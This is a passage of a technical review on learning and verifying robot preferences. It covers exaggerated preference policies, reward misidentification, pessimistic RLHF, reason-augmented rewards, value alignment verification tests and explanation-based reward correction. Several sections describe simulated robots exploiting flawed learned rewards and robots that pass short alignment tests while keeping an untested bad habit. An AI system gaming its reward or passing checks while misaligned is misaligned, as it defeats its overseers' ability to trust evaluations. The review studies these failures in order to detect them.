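A user may want more of a quality than the robot has ever shown. Someone who wants an arm to lift a cube over a tall obstacle can't choose a high enough run if the arm never makes one. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, approach such behavior in small steps. In each round, the robot makes several dozen runs, and the user picks the best 40% on a single quality, such as height. The program trains one version of the policy on those runs and another on all successful runs so far, then exaggerates the difference between them:

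new probability of a run ∝ p(run) · (p(run | preferred) / p(run))ʷ.

Here p(run) is the ordinary probability of a run, p(run | preferred) is its probability among the chosen runs, and w controls how strong the exaggeration is. Suppose high lifts make up 10% of all runs and 25% of the chosen ones. With w = 1, the new policy would make high lifts 25% of the time. With w = 2, high lifts get a weight of 0.1 × 2.5² = 0.625 and the others get 0.9 × (0.75/0.9)² = 0.625. The weights are equal, so half of all lifts would be high. The formula is an idealization because the program applies the exaggeration to actions rather than to whole runs. Some of the new lifts may be higher than any before, and the user can choose those in the next round.

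On a real arm, three rounds of 50 runs each raised the cube's maximum height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. In separate experiments, the arm learned to finish its task in 10.8 seconds instead of 19.8 and to throw the cube 4.5 times as far. It still succeeded at the task more than 90% of the time in most rounds. When the researchers pushed some qualities harder in simulation, the success rate fell by 20% to 30%.

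That drop is easy to see because Rho and colleagues measured success alongside the quality they were changing. A loss in another motion quality would be harder to notice. The second version of the policy trains only on successful runs, which helps the robot keep achieving the goal, but the selection doesn't stop the arm from moving more jerkily as it lifts higher. The user could ask for smoothness in the next round, but the arm might then lose some of the height.

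Some other methods also still struggle with requests for two qualities at once. *TacStyle* (2026), which adjusts how a robot uses touch, learns one dimension of style at a time and leaves requests such as "wipe firmly but slowly" to future work. Its instructions also came from a language model with extra knowledge of the task, and real users' instructions may be much vaguer.

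## Learned rewards that fit the data and still misread the preference

Researchers often judge a learned reward by its held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons it predicts correctly among those kept out of training. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards that did very well on this measure, but simulated robots trained with those rewards often failed at their tasks.

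In the first task, called Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. In the second, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third it scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each pair of runs, a program used the task's true reward function to judge which was better. The runs came from a policy that did the task well, with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones so that the runs varied in quality. Pairing 324 runs in every possible way gave 52,326 comparisons per task, far more than people would provide. The test used 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.

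| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain these failures. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy above the one trained on the true reward. For Reacher, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4.

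The feeding robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head, and the scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. Reacher's learned reward was correctly higher for reaching the target than for only folding up, but it was higher still for folding up and then spinning.

### How a motion feature gets credit for success

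The feeding robot's reward depended on the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Suppose positions in front of the mouth are positive and positions behind it are negative. The right reward is minus the distance to the mouth, which is −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front and 0 when it arrives. Minus the signed position gives the same two values. But if the spoon goes 10 cm past the mouth, the distance reward is −10 and the signed-position reward is +10. In most training runs the spoon approached from the front, where the two rewards agree, so the comparisons provided little evidence about which one was right.

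In Reacher, the arm's joints happened to turn slightly faster in states with high reward, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. Suppose, for illustration, that the learned reward is −10 × distance + 0.02 × speed, and no training run has a speed above 5. The bonus is at most 0.1 in those runs, which is too small to change many comparisons. But an arm that spins at 1,000 earns a bonus of 20. If the arm can never be more than 1 unit from the target, missing the target lowers the reward by at most 10, so spinning earns more than reaching the target. The held-out runs are no faster than the training runs, so testing on them doesn't expose the error.

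When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds from Reacher's inputs, the robot did much better. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help the feeding robot, because the error in its learned reward involved a relevant one, the spoon's position. Choosing good features is therefore not enough if the training runs cover only part of a feature's range.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in scratching. Scratching improved greatly when the researchers added a feature for whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion, which the network had failed to learn from contact, movement and force.

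Noise in the answers made the policies much worse, even though accuracy on data kept out of training stayed high. In one case, a reward with 99.5% accuracy on that data led to worse behavior than one with 98.5%. Asking for new comparisons as the robot learned, as Christiano and colleagues had done, still produced a poor policy after 50 rounds, even though the test error was very low.

A program gave all the answers, so these mistakes can happen even when the person is consistent. The robots also failed in ways that anyone watching would notice. This kind of mistake, called causal confusion, is probably more dangerous for preferences about motion. If a person prefers smooth runs and the smooth runs in the data are also slow, the robot may learn to move slowly and jerkily. It would still complete its task, so the success rate wouldn't reveal the mistake.

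### Accurate on the data, wrong where the robot goes

More generally, Fluri and colleagues (2025), cited in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found that a reward with low prediction error can still lead to a policy with high regret. Such a policy earns much less true reward than the best policy would.

A learned reward can have a low average error and still be badly wrong on rare runs. Suppose it is exactly right except on one run in a thousand, which it scores 10 points too high. Its average error is only 0.01, but if those 10 points make the run look like the best one available, a robot that maximizes the reward will choose it every time. Low error is reassuring only if the data cover the behavior the trained robot will produce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this problem as a shift between the distribution used to train the reward and the one the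 optimized policy creates.

Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that there is a problem with four options in which fitting a reward the usual way produces a policy whose average reward is at least 0.1 below the best possible, however many comparisons are used. This happens even when people answer exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

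Suppose a robot can carry a cup in three ways, A, B and C. A person answers 1,000 comparisons between A and B, which establish that A is better, and just one between A and C. If C is truly 1 point worse than A, the person will still pick C with probability σ(−1), or 0.27. If they do, the fitted reward will rank C highest, and the robot will use it. The average loss is 0.27 points, and another million comparisons between A and B won't reduce it.

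Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to have the robot judge each policy by the lowest reward still plausible given the data, an approach called pessimism. The loss then shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, if the comparisons cover the features of the best behavior well. They don't have to cover every bad behavior, because the robot avoids what it knows little about. For neural networks, researchers can only approximate pessimism, for example by keeping the new policy close to the original one. Tien and colleagues tried a penalty for leaving the training data, but it made the behavior worse because the robot learned to exploit the penalty too.

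Luo and colleagues found that even a rising success rate can be misleading. A robot had to open the middle of several drawers, and a reward model called Robometer scored its attempts from camera images. After training on these scores in simulation, the robot succeeded 10.2 percentage points more often, but it also failed by opening the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. When the researchers instead trained it on the simulator's record of whether it had completed the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

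Before training, Robometer had looked accurate. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure hid this because wrong-drawer failures were only about 17% of all failures. In most of the others the robot accomplished little and was easy to mark down, so Robometer scored the success higher 91% of the time against that group (0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91% = 85%). Robometer also scored opening the wrong drawer far above doing almost nothing, so training turned failures where the robot did little into wrong-drawer failures as well as successes.

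On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% of trials after training with Robometer, compared with 10% after training on task completion. To fix this, Luo and colleagues edited the simulated images so that every object not named in the instruction stayed in its original place. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9 points.

The problem in this example mostly affects the goal level, because the robot moves well but acts on the wrong object. The repair also depends on the goal specifying an object. It's hard to see how the same kind of edit could remove a jerky movement from the images. Poor coverage in general probably affects motion more than goals, since there are many more ways to carry a cup than places to put it.

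Language models have a similar problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that reward models with higher accuracy on a standard benchmark tended, if anything, to produce worse language models.

### Attaching a reason to a comparison

A person who prefers one run to another can often say why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses these reasons to separate the cause of a preference from features that merely accompany it. In its main example, a robot should handle the larger of two cubes. When the training task is to pick up a cube, the larger one is always red, so the comparisons fit "larger" and "red" equally well. However, each comparison comes with the reason that the cube is larger.

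A network turns each run τ into a list of numbers, φ(τ). A language model, which stays fixed, turns the task description into a list θ and the reason into a list ψ, both of the same length as φ(τ). The reward is φ(τ)·θ. The method then splits φ(τ) into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²)·ψ and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason.

Multiplying each part by θ also splits the reward into r_reason and r_rest. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to r_reason alone, so the stated reason has to explain the person's choice. It adds a penalty of (r_rest(A) − r_rest(B))², which pushes the two runs toward equal scores on everything else. A third term keeps r_reason from accounting for the whole reward.

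For example, suppose ψ is (1, 0), θ is (0.8, 0.6), and the network currently represents the preferred run as (2, 3) and the other as (1, 0). Their scores for the reason are 1.6 and 0.8, which gives the person's choice a probability of 0.69. Their scores for the rest are 1.8 and 0, so the penalty is 3.24. Either difference would be enough for ordinary training, because both favor the preferred run. Here, training increases the first difference and shrinks the second.

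Nothing in this arithmetic ties "larger" to size. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could represent redness in the direction of ψ and fit the data perfectly. But Hwang and colleagues made the larger cube red for picking and pulling and blue for pushing and placing, and kept the reason the same throughout, so size, unlike color, can explain all the choices along this shared direction. The method therefore seems to need both the reasons and tasks in which the accompanying feature varies.

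After training on camera images, the researchers swapped the colors and measured how often each reward still ranked the right run higher:

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task at a time | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Comparisons, all tasks together | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Reasons as an extra training signal | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| Reasons separated from the rest | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

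The reward with 5% accuracy on pulling had scored 100% before the swap. It had learned the color almost perfectly.

The gains were smaller when the network got the cubes' sizes, colors and positions directly instead of images. With two training tasks, separating the reasons raised accuracy on picking from 60% to 82%. With four training tasks, it was slightly less accurate on pulling than comparisons without reasons (86% against 91%). In another test, background color correlated with which runs were preferred, and the reasons varied from one comparison to the next. A looser version of the method, which requires only that the reason explain more of the difference than everything else, worked best. After the background colors changed, it was 79% accurate on pushing, compared with 23% for ordinary comparisons.

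Policies trained on the new rewards also succeeded more often after the cubes changed color. In a separate set of tasks, accuracy on data unlike the training data had a correlation of 0.92 with the policy's success. Held-out accuracy can therefore be useful evidence if the held-out runs break the correlations in the training runs, but someone must first suspect which correlation to break.

People don't have to explain every answer, because the method treats an answer without a reason as an ordinary comparison. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, accuracy on the picking task after the swap was 78%. It was 82% with reasons for all of them and 54% with ordinary training on that task alone.

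Wrong reasons are likely to be more harmful, but Hwang and colleagues didn't test them and mention unreliable reasons only as a limitation. If someone prefers a run because the arm stayed away from their face, but says it was because the arm was faster, training credits speed and pushes the two runs' scores for everything else closer together, including distance to the face. That could be worse than having no reason. A program wrote all the reasons in these experiments. People can probably give reliable reasons for goals, such as wanting the larger cube. Their reasons for preferring a motion are more doubtful, given that many of Basu and colleagues' participants couldn't recognize their own driving.

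### Separating what people want from how they err

If people can be wrong about their reasons, they can also make mistakes in their demonstrations and comparisons. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a machine could work out, just by observing a person, both what they want and what mistakes they make. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the person's wishes into actions and includes their biases and slips.

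Suppose a person holds a cup upright when calm and tilts it when in a hurry. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty | An upright cup | Best action when calm, worst in a hurry |
| Contrary | A tilted cup | Worst action when calm, best in a hurry |
| Habitual | Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine |
| Flawless | Upright when calm, tilted in a hurry | Always the best action |

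All four predict exactly the same behavior, so watching the person for longer will not help. But they call for very different behavior from the robot, which should always keep the cup upright if the person is hasty and spill the coffee if they are contrary. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that *any* reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. The basic ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning is less severe, because observing a perfect planner in enough different environments can largely resolve it.

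Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward. By this measure, the contrary explanation, which may seem absurdly complicated, is hardly more complicated than the hasty one. It only adds two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner. The habitual explanation is close to the simplest possible, because it needs little more than a program for the person's behavior, and any other explanation has to generate that same behavior.

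They then argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is usually more complicated than these, because it must also record which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. I think this is the weaker part of the case, because a sensible explanation could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate what the person does. Even then, simplicity would hardly distinguish it from the explanation with the opposite preferences.

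Avoiding this problem requires some assumption about people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also assumes either that the person is close to optimal or that the robot already knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. Assuming that the person is close to optimal rules out a contrary person who does nearly the worst possible thing.

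The experiments used grid mazes and simulated demonstrators, some of them shortsighted, overconfident or easily tempted. A neural network learned how the demonstrators planned while the robot inferred their rewards. When the network started as a near-optimal planner, the robot earned an average of 86% of the possible reward, and with known rewards for some tasks it earned 90%. Assuming that the demonstrators made only random errors gave 80%, and assuming that they were perfect gave 67%.

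Without either extra assumption, the robot learned an almost useless reward and earned 3%. Yet for a perfect demonstrator, this version predicted 72% of the actions in new mazes, compared with 64% for the version that started near-optimal.

The modest assumptions restore much of the inference, but the learned planner was less precise than an exact one. When the demonstrator was perfect, an exact planner earned 98%, compared with 87% for the learned planner with some known rewards. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than inferring nothing. However, a robot with the right model of the bias can learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one.

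Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies at every level, but I expect it to cause the most trouble for motion. Nearly everyone agrees that dropping a cup is a mistake, so a designer can build that assumption into the robot. People agree much less on whether a driver who stays one second behind the next car likes driving that way or just has a bad habit.

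## A short test of whether a robot shares a person's values

Someone who knows exactly what they want still has to check whether a robot has learned it, and nobody can watch a robot in every possible situation. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown and colleagues look for a few test questions that only a robot with the right values will answer all correctly.

### What counts as aligned

The value of a policy at a state is the total reward it can expect from that state onward. Brown and colleagues call a robot's policy π aligned to within ε if

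V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where both values use the person's reward function and V* is the best value any policy could achieve. With ε = 0, the robot has to do as well as possible everywhere, including in situations that rarely come up.

The tolerance ε determines which faults count as misalignment, and a value that seems strict for the goal can be very loose for the movement. In the coffee example, suppose that run B, with a reward of 8.3, is the best the robot could do. With an ε of 1, a robot that fails to deliver the coffee is not aligned. But a robot that delivers it in 14 seconds with a tilt of 0.4, four times the tilt of run B, earns 7.4 and is still considered aligned.

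This definition compares what the robot achieves, not the numbers in its reward function. Suppose a person's weights are 50 for reaching a goal, −1 for each step on land and −50 for each step in water. A robot with weights of 100, −2 and −100 will always behave in the same way, even though all three numbers differ. A robot with weights of 50, 1 and −50 differs from the person in only one number, by 2. But if it discounts each step by 1% relative to the one before, walking on land forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, twice the reward for reaching the goal, so the robot never goes there.

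The definition also ignores how a robot ranks options below the best one. A robot that confuses the second-best route with the third-best still counts as aligned if it always takes the best one. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a stricter check, which compares how the learned and true rewards rank a whole set of trajectories, partly because finding the best policy for each learned reward would take too much computation.

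### Turning best actions into inequalities

Brown and colleagues' exact test assumes that the person's and the robot's rewards are both linear in the same features, with weights w for the person and w′ for the robot. It also assumes that the robot is rational, meaning it always chooses an action that is best under its own reward.

Take a state s in which action a is best for the person and action b is worse. Let μ(s, a) be the feature totals that follow if the robot takes action a and then continues with the person's best policy, and define μ(s, b) in the same way. Since a is better for the person,

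w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0.

The test requires the same of the robot:

w′·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0.

As with demonstrations, this inequality keeps one half of the space of possible weights. Each pair of a best action and a worse one gives another half-space, and a robot passes if its weights lie inside all of them.

To see why this is enough, suppose for simplicity that the person has one best action in each state. If a robot satisfies every inequality, it can't gain, by its own standards, from departing from the person's best policy for a single step. By a standard result about sequential decisions, a policy that can't be improved by changing one step is the best policy overall, so the person's best policy is also the robot's. Because the inequalities are strict, no ties could lead the robot to choose something else.

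The strict inequality also rules out the all-zero reward, which is consistent with any demonstration but makes both sides of every comparison zero.

A grid of 30 cells with four moves in each can produce 90 inequalities, but most are usually redundant. For example, if each step on land lowers the robot's reward, and the robot would walk over four land cells to avoid one water cell, then it would also walk over two. A computer can find and delete the inequalities that follow from the others, and the remaining ones form the test.

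### Two questions for an island

Brown and colleagues describe a robot crossing a small island, with the weights used above: 50 for the goal, −1 for land and −50 for water. Two questions are enough, each asking the robot which of two routes it prefers. The first checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking over land. The second offers a detour over four land cells or a shortcut through one water cell. Under the person's weights, the detour scores −4 and the shortcut scores −50, so the detour is better by 46.

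Here is how robots with various weights would do:

| Goal, land, water | Goal or more land? | Detour or water? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, −1, −50 | goal | detour (−4 against −50) | passes |
| 100, −2, −100 | goal | detour (−8 against −100) | passes |
| 50, −1, −5 | goal | detour (−4 against −5) | passes |
| 50, −1, −4 | goal | tie (−4 against −4) | fails |
| 50, −1, 0 | goal | water (−4 against 0) | fails |
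| −50, −1, −50 | more land | detour (−4 against −50) | fails |

The robot in the third row penalizes water only a tenth as much as the person does. It still passes, rightly, because it will behave exactly as the person wants on this island. On another island, where staying dry takes a detour of ten cells, it would walk through the water while the person would go around. A pass therefore applies only to the environment tested, and a robot moved to a new one needs a new test.

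### Other ways of asking

The tester doesn't have to ask about routes. Brown and colleagues show that several kinds of question lead to the same check:

- **Weights.** The tester asks for w′ and puts it into the inequalities.
- **Rewards.** The tester asks how much reward the robot assigns to particular states and solves for the weights. On the island, one goal cell, one land cell and one water cell are enough.
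- **Values.** The tester asks how much total reward the robot expects from particular states and actions. If it expects 47 from a land cell and 48 from the next cell on its best route, it must assign −1 to the first cell (ignoring any discount). The rewards then give the weights.
- **Preferences between trajectories.** The tester shows two runs whose feature totals differ by exactly μ(s, a) − μ(s, b). The robot's choice shows directly whether the inequality holds, without any numbers.

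With all four, the length of the test depends on the number of features or inequalities, not on the number of states.

Asking the robot what it would *do* is less informative. The robot with a water weight of −4 is indifferent between the detour and the water, so it may choose the detour when tested and look aligned, then walk through the water the next day. A robot with the all-zero reward could also get every answer right by luck. An action shows only that the robot rates no other action higher, but an aligned robot must also rate the worse actions lower. Tests based only on actions can catch many bad robots, but they can't guarantee that the ones that pass are aligned.

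That is a problem for robots trained by imitation, which may have no reward function to ask about, so a tester may have access only to their actions.

### A driving test for cars

On the island, the person's weights are known. Most people can't state theirs, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's choices between trajectories in the driving simulator of Sadigh and colleagues. If a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, then their weights w satisfy w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0, where Φ lists a trajectory's feature totals. This inequality defines another half-space, and a robot can be asked to choose between the same two trajectories. The method collects the person's answers on informative pairs, chosen as in the earlier driving studies, and then reduces them to a shorter test.

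With simulated people, the best tests identified aligned and misaligned robots with 100% accuracy, and one needed only six questions. A robot that guessed would pass a six-question test once in 64 attempts. The questions were about how the car drove, so this is a good result for motion preferences.

In a pilot with real human labels, accuracy was only 72%. One likely problem is that a strict test fails a perfectly aligned robot whenever the person who wrote the test got an answer wrong. Someone who answers 5% of questions wrong has about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of getting all six right. Allowing the robot a wrong answer or two would help, but would also let more bad robots through. The 72% figure also doesn't separate the two kinds of error, and passing a dangerous car is much worse than failing a good one.

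Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, rebuilt the method from scratch and confirmed that it is highly accurate with few questions and makes few errors of either kind. They also extended it to rewards that depend nonlinearly on features and to robots with more possible actions. They tested these extensions in gridworlds like the island, so the results don't show how much better than 72% a test could do with real people.

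### Two environments in place of infinitely many

Brown and colleagues prove that the tester doesn't always have to retest the robot on every new island. If the tester can build any environment, two specially built ones are enough to verify alignment across an infinite set of environments that have the same states and reward but differ in what the robot can do and what its actions lead to.

One way to build such environments is to offer the robot gambles. This method first rescales the person's reward so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. On the island, water is then 0, the goal is 1 and land is (−1 + 50)/(50 + 50) = 0.49. In one environment, a robot standing on land can stay there forever or take a gamble with a 47% chance of the goal forever and a 53% chance of water forever. A robot with the person's values stays. The other environment raises the chance of the goal to 51%,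 so that robot should gamble. If a robot makes both choices correctly, its own rescaled reward for land must lie between 0.47 and 0.51. Each environment contains a choice like this for every state.

This catches the robot whose penalty for water was too small. With weights of 50, −1 and −5, its rescaled reward for land is 4/55, or 0.07, so it takes the 47% gamble and fails the test.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The person must have an explicit reward for every state, accurate enough to set the odds, and the robot must be rational. The tester must also see what the robot would do in every state of both environments, so even a test with only two environments can involve many choices. This may all be possible in a simulator, but a tester in a real kitchen can't offer a robot arm exact gambles such as a 47% chance of holding a cup perfectly upright forever.

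### A bad habit that is not on the list

All of these tests depend on which features the tester includes. Suppose the robot on the island has legs, and the person dislikes heavy footsteps, subtracting 5 for each one. The tester didn't think of footsteps, so the test covers only the goal, land and water. The robot has the person's weights for those three, but its reward function also adds 0.5 for each heavy footstep.

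The robot still passes the test. Its penalty is 4 − 2 = 2 for the four-cell detour and 49.5 for the water, so it prefers the detour. Each extra land cell still adds a penalty of 0.5, so it prefers reaching the goal to walking further. After passing, it stamps across the island. On a walk of six cells, the person loses 30 compared with a robot that steps softly.

The test would have detected a stronger habit. With a bonus of 2 per heavy step, each land cell would be worth 1 to the robot, and it would keep walking around instead of going to the goal. So a missing motion feature is most likely to go unnoticed when it is too weak to change whether the robot pursues the goal, which is probably true of most bad habits of movement.

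The test can reveal a feature missing from the robot's list, but not one missing from the tester's. If the tester knows about footsteps and shows two runs that differ only in how heavy the steps are, a robot with no feature for footsteps has no preference between them and fails.

Brown and colleagues offer two replies to the worry about shared features. The first is that features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the state, including ones a neural network has learned from raw observations, so a linear reward is less restrictive than it sounds. This is true, but the robot and the tester may still not share these richer features. A tester would also find it hard to say how much they care about a particular output of a network.

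The other reply is that robots can learn to notice when a feature is missing and ask for it, as Bobu and colleagues' robot arm did after an unexplained push. However, *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) argues that it is unreasonable to assume a robot's features will naturally match a person's. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) call one kind of mistake "feature confusion". The same arm made such a mistake when people kept a cup away from their bodies and it inferred that they were protecting a laptop. A robot confused in this way has no reason to ask. It would need varied input to notice the mistake, which would make a short test longer.

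A feature may also be on the list but badly learned, in which case the robot needs more data about it rather than a new feature. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes a way to tell, on a simulated arm, whether the robot learned a feature badly or lacks it. The robot generates varied training data itself for badly learned features and asks the person about missing ones.

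### Letting the robot explain its reward

Brown and colleagues' test can detect that a robot doesn't share a person's values, but it can't correct the robot. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), try to do both. In their example, a self-driving car has learned from drivers who stopped for people walking dogs, but it has never encountered a dog alone. The data fit both a reward for stopping only for pedestrians with dogs and a reward for stopping for either pedestrians or dogs. The person wants the second.

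The tester picks a familiar situation, a person with two dogs, and asks the car to explain its reward there. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud et al., 2024) gives an example in which the car attributes 0.5 to pedestrians and dogs together, 0.25 to pedestrians, 0.15 to dogs and 0.1 to other objects. The low figure for dogs suggests that the car may not stop for a dog on its own. The tester rejects the explanation, and the car offers another from a different reward function that also fits the data. The tester says which of the two is closer to the right reasoning, and the car updates its reward.

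If the reward is linear, one perfect explanation from the tester is enough to identify it, because the explanation is the gradient of the reward with respect to the features, and the gradient of w·φ is w. But a person who could write down w wouldn't need the car to learn it. Asking the tester to rank two explanations is more realistic. Under idealized assumptions, each ranking halves the set of remaining rewards on average, so ten rankings would eliminate 99.9% of the original set. In their experiments, Mahmud and colleagues used 64 rankings for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks.

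They tested this in five small simulated worlds in which the training data contained misleading correlations. In the world with the dogs, a car that learned only from ranked trajectories earned an average of −4.19 in new situations. With ranked explanations it earned −2.01, and the best possible was −2.00. Beyond 128, more ranked trajectories didn't help for linear rewards, because the new ones contained nothing about unfamiliar situations.

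The type of explanation made a big difference. Saliency maps show how strongly a feature counts but not whether it counts for or against. With saliency maps, the car in the dog world earned −15.6, far worse than with no explanations. It had learned that dogs mattered, but not that it should avoid hitting them.

Mahmud and colleagues criticize the earlier test because it can only check situations that occurred in training. This criticism is fair for tests like the one on the island, although the two-environment theorem is an exception in principle. But their own method has a similar gap. The car can only explain its reward in terms of the features it has, so its explanations will leave out jerky braking if no feature measures it. Their analysis also assumes that the tester ranks every explanation correctly, but people who struggle to read a formula in temporal logic may not do much better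 with a list of feature weights.

### Letting the robot test itself

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) leaves the testing to the robot. Their robot estimates how badly it might be doing and asks for more demonstrations until the answer is good enough. It measures its shortfall as

(V* − V^π) / (V* − V^random),

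where V^random is the value of acting at random. If the best policy earns 40, the robot earns 36 and random behavior earns −40, the shortfall is 4/80, or 5%. Dividing by the second difference makes the figure meaningful to a person, because doubling every reward leaves it unchanged.

The robot doesn't know the true reward, so it draws many reward functions that are plausible given the demonstrations and computes its shortfall under each. It then sorts the shortfalls and uses one near the high end as its estimate. For example, suppose it draws 100 reward functions and needs a bound that its shortfall stays below with 90% probability. The 90th-smallest shortfall would often be too low because the sample is limited, so the robot uses roughly the 95th. If this is below the limit the person set, the robot says that it has seen enough demonstrations.

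On a 5-by-5 grid with four features, the bound on the shortfall came close to zero after five or six demonstrations and was nearly always correct. In a user study, robots reached the level of performance that people had asked for, and the demonstrations didn't have to be perfect or too numerous. This is useful for people who can't judge when a robot has learned enough. But the robot is uncertain only about the weights and takes the list of features as given. The robot that stamps across the island could compute a shortfall of nearly zero, because none of the reward functions it considers include footsteps.

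By 2026, methods of this kind had become better at finding features people neglect when they teach. The robot built by Merker and colleagues asks about features that vary suspiciously across demonstrations. It judges how much variation is suspicious by comparison with simulated robots, some of which take a feature into account while others ignore it. This would work for footsteps if they were on the list of candidate features. A language model helps narrow the list to features likely to matter for the task, but somebody still has to supply the candidates.

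A person watching the robot can judge it without a list. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, notes that a human verdict can apply to any task and is closer to what was intended than any other label. Anyone standing on the island would hear the stamping at once. The survey also notes that these verdicts are costly to obtain, and people can give them only for behavior they have seen.

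## Why one check does not serve every level

Anyone who hears the robot stamping across the island has found a fault that a test of its values can miss. The same listener may not notice that the robot has learned the wrong goal, if the wrong goal happens to be in the same place as the right one. Every check on a learned preference works well at some levels and gives little or no information at others:

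| Check | What it measures | Where it works best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | The share of runs that end as they should | Goals | How the robot moved; a wrong reward that happens to give the right result |
| Satisfaction of a formula | Whether a run obeys every written rule | Goals and the order of steps | Differences of degree; anything nobody wrote a rule for |
| Held-out accuracy | The share of new comparisons that the reward predicts correctly | The level at which most of the test pairs differ | Levels that are rare in the test; behavior outside the data |
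| Distance between rewards | How differently two reward functions value behavior | Any level for which someone has the true reward | Errors in the reward that serves as the standard |
| Ratings by users | How much people like the runs they watched | Movement and finish | Situations nobody watched; the reason a run went well |

Coffee runs A and B both deliver the coffee, so they score the same on success rate, although the person prefers B because the cup tilts less. Run C never delivers the coffee, but its tilt is zero, so a check on tilt alone would rank it first.

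With a good model of the robot, an engineer can sometimes prove that every possible run satisfies a formula, while success rates and ratings depend on a sample of runs. But the proof covers only the rules as written, including the cutoffs someone chose.

Ratings need no formula, list of features or true reward, so they are the natural check for movement. They are weaker evidence about goals. Someone who watches ten successful deliveries can't tell whether the robot's goal is to put the coffee on the table or to put the cup in the corner where the table stands.

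### How a reward without tilt scores 95%

Suppose a learned reward gives 10 for delivering the coffee and subtracts 0.1 per second, but has no term for tilt. The researchers test it on 100 comparisons kept out of training. In 90, one run delivered the coffee and the other failed. In the remaining 10, both runs delivered it.

The reward gets all 90 of the first kind right. In the other 10, where both runs succeed, it always ranks the faster one higher, which we assume matches the person's choice half the time. That makes 95 correct answers out of 100.

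Now suppose a second reward has learned about tilt but sometimes mistakes a cup left beside the table for a delivery:

| Comparisons | Reward without tilt | Reward with tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Success against failure (90) | 90 right (100%) | 85 right (94%) |
| Success against success (10) | 5 right (50%) | 9 right (90%) |
| All (100) | 95% | 94% |

The second-to-last row shows that the reward without tilt does no better than chance when both runs succeed. Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would miss this and choose that reward. The split also shows that the second reward has a different fault, in recognizing deliveries.

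A success rate would not reveal the problem with the first reward either. That reward assigns 9.0 to A and 8.6 to B, so a robot that maximizes it always chooses A, which delivers the coffee every time but with three times the tilt of B.

The 95% depends as much on the mix of pairs in the test as on the reward. With equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, the same reward would score 75%, and with only successful runs it would score 50%. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to compare unless researchers also report the mix.

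Reporting accuracy by level also requires enough pairs at each level. Ten is too few, because random guessing would get at least eight right about 5% of the time. With 100 pairs of successful runs, the standard error of the accuracy is at most 5 percentage points. In some of these pairs, both runs should take equally long, because otherwise a reward based on speed rather than tilt could still score well.

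Researchers who collected the answers separately for each quality, as in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, can also report the accuracy for each one.

### Distances between reward functions

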